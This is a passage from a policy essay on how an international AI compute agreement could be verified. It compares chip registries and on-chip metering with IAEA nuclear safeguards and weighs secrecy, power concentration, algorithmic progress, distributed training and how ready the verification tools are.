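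The IAEA responded by looking for undeclared activity as well. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places in these countries at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium. The agency has also used satellite images and documents from member states, for instance in Iran.

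Like Iraq's accounts, a chip registry cannot reveal what was never entered in it. The 5,000 missing chips are a comparatively easy case because they were registered. To find unregistered chips, the draft relies on national intelligence and whistleblowers. It bans retaliation against informants and promises asylum for them and their families.

In one respect chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can count them individually, whereas a plant that processes tonnes of uranium as powder or liquid always has some measurement error. But the comparison fails in other ways:

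- Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can collect months later. A training run leaves no such trace on a chip, so someone has to record it at the time.
- The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure fairly stable. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve.
- The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to inspect the two strongest AI powers, so the US-Soviet missile treaties are a better political precedent.

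### Secrets and concentrated power

Inspectors who can see what a data centre is doing may also learn trade or military secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal something strategically important. The usual proposal is to show the other side only hashes and verdicts. The draft agreement also allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues worry that other members may find this unfair. The bigger problem is that a government planning a forbidden run would choose a site with fewer inspectors, such as a military data centre.

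Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover even very secret uses of AI, and look for verification methods that would work in that case. They think such methods are possible for computation in data centres, but they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious effort.

Another objection is that the people who run such a system would gain too much power. Under the draft, amendments take effect when the executive council agrees on them, so two governments could change the rules for every other member. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

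Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the system, but argue that a superintelligence in private hands would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control it. Only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this convincing. Scher and colleagues also suggest shared control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency, and these safeguards don't depend on that expectation. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

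This concern is strongest for the power to switch chips off remotely. Ansari thinks the main obstacle is political, because many states would not accept a single authority with this power. Researchers have suggested requiring several independent countries to agree before anyone disables a chip, but he finds that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### Fewer chips, spread more widely

Better algorithms threaten any agreement based on counting chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. At that rate, a single H100 could in three years do more than 16 can do today, and 16 is the most the draft leaves unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of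 7.2.

The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But they admit that a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The research ban would therefore be harder to verify than the chip limits it is meant to protect.

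How useful it is to count chips as algorithms improve depends on the agreement's purpose. If the aim is to slow the largest projects, counting chips still helps, because a company with 100,000 chips also benefits from better algorithms and stays ahead of one with 16. If the aim is to prevent anyone from ever building a certain kind of model, the limit on chips has to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually have to check consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and don't consider it desirable.

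A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so the rule would cover such a run, but inspectors would still have to find it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 H100s for 100 days, which could be split among 20 sites with 15 chips each. Intelligence agencies could easily miss sites that small. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need more than 1,900 such sites, and the cheater would have to obtain 29,000 chips without anyone noticing.

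Both calculations ignore the extra computation that slow connections may require. Harack and colleagues assume that a run can be spread out with almost no penalty and that algorithms may improve quickly. They conclude that verification would have to include small data centres, but still think it could work.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari compared 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud companies keep usage records. He expects chip registries and signal-delay checks to need engineering work but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant compute meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches still need research and development.

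Using figures from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, he writes that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough chips have it. If development had begun when he published this in April 2026, the meters would come into widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that chip production may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to put the meters into every new chip. Scher and colleagues, who rely on the same report, knew of no significant progress towards such chips when they wrote in late 2025.

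Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They could outline a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. They think the three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they expect that operators could get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure.

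Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. This conflicts less with Ansari's finding than it seems to, because their scheme adds verification devices to existing data centres and so doesn't have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones. But the devices must work against a hostile state, and experiments with outside sensors have so far used a single chip or simulated data. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more widely about hardware-based verification between states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

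Scher and colleagues would not wait for better hardware, because they believe their agreement would be technically sufficient today. Inspectors would be in the data centres, and chips that nobody could verify would stay off. An early agreement would therefore be expensive for companies whose chips stood idle, and it would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors, which neither government has publicly offered to do.
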